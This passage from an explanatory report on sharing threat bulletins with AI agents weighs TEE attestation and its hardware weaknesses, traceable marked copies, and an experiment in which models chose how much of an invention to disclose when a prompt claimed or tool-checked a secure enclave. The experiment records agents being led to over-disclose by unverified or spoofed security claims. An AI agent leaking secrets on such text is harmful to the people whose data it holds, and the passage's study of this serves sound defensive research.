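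Siddique, who advocates the approach, acknowledges that attestation proves only which code and policy the hardware measured, not whether the policy is good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, the chip maker's attestation system and an up-to-date list of approved software. If the ISAC forgets to remove a version with a known flaw from the list, that version will still pass.

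The hardware is also weaker against someone with physical access to it. Siddique cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched Intel and AMD systems. A provider that runs its own servers has that access. Attestation would probably stop a careless provider, but a determined one might get around it.

The bulletin must also stay inside the TEE. If the approved agent calls an ordinary hosted model, the text leaves with the request. If the gate shows the credit union's name to the provider's night analyst, as it may have to, the analyst can type the name into any other program.

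### Tracing copies

The last method gives each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. The ISAC might write "staff received" in one member's bulletin and "employees received" in another's. With *k* such choices, it can make 2^*k* versions, so eight choices give 256, enough for an ISAC of 200 members.

Language models weaken this method badly, because an agent that summarises the bulletin replaces most of the wording. If only *m* choices survive, the number of members whose copies match the leak is on average about:

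```text
200 / 2^m

m = 8:   about 1 member
m = 5:   about 6 members
m = 0:   all 200 members
```

A trace based on facts lasts longer, because a summary might keep the facts. The ISAC could truthfully tell one member the month of the attack and another the victim's region. But some members would then get less useful bulletins, and two members who compared their copies could find and remove the differences.

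Another kind of trace is a web address that the ISAC controls and includes in only one copy. The ISAC gets an alert if anyone visits the address. This works less well in threat bulletins because recipients routinely look up the addresses in them, so an agent at the bank could trigger the alert while doing its normal work.

Tracing doesn't directly prevent leaks, though members who know about it may take more care. It works only if the leaked text gets back to the ISAC, and it shows which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If the provider leaks the domain from the copy the bank gave it, the trace leads to the bank. The bank can narrow down the source by giving each company it shares with a differently marked copy.

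### Whether a model can judge the evidence

An agent's operator could let the model decide whether the other side is secure enough to receive a secret. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models make that decision in a negotiation. An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description may use it without paying. In the proposed solution, an "NDAI zone", both sides send agents to negotiate inside a TEE that deletes everything if they reach no deal, so the inventor's agent can safely reveal all the details.

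Bottazzi and Park had ten models play the inventor's agent for ten inventions under four conditions. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. The prompt stated either that the agent was outside a TEE or that it was inside one. In two of the conditions where the prompt said it was inside, the model also had to call a tool that checked the attestation and reported a pass or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

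| Model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Claim and passed check | Claim and failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
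| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

Compared with the claim alone, a failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, by between 40% and 99%, while a passed check increased it in seven models and reduced it in three. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

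The second half of that conclusion may be a little harsh. The passed and failed conditions differ only in the tool's result, and every model disclosed more after a pass than after a failure. Compared with the bare claim, both conditions also add a tool and an instruction to use it, either of which could have changed the replies. GPT-4o's median score after a pass was zero, which could reflect extra caution or trouble with the additional step.

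The results are still a poor basis for trusting a model with the disclosure decision. Claiming a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the prompt, without evidence, raised average disclosure by 47%. A tendency to send less after a failed check is also not enough when an agent should send nothing. GPT-5.2 disclosed more after a failed check than five of the other models did when the prompt simply claimed a TEE.

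No model in the experiment was running in a TEE, and the tool returned invented results. The test is still valid because a model would receive only text from a real tool too, and it cannot tell a genuine "verified: true" from one that an attacker wrote. Ordinary code can check the hardware's signature before it releases the data. If that check fails, the code can keep the secret out of the model's context so that the model cannot disclose it.

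A genuine attestation pass also doesn't show that the recipient is allowed to have the information. The insurer could run approved software on sound hardware and still be outside the AMBER audience, so the bank's code has to check the domain's reader set as well as the attestation.
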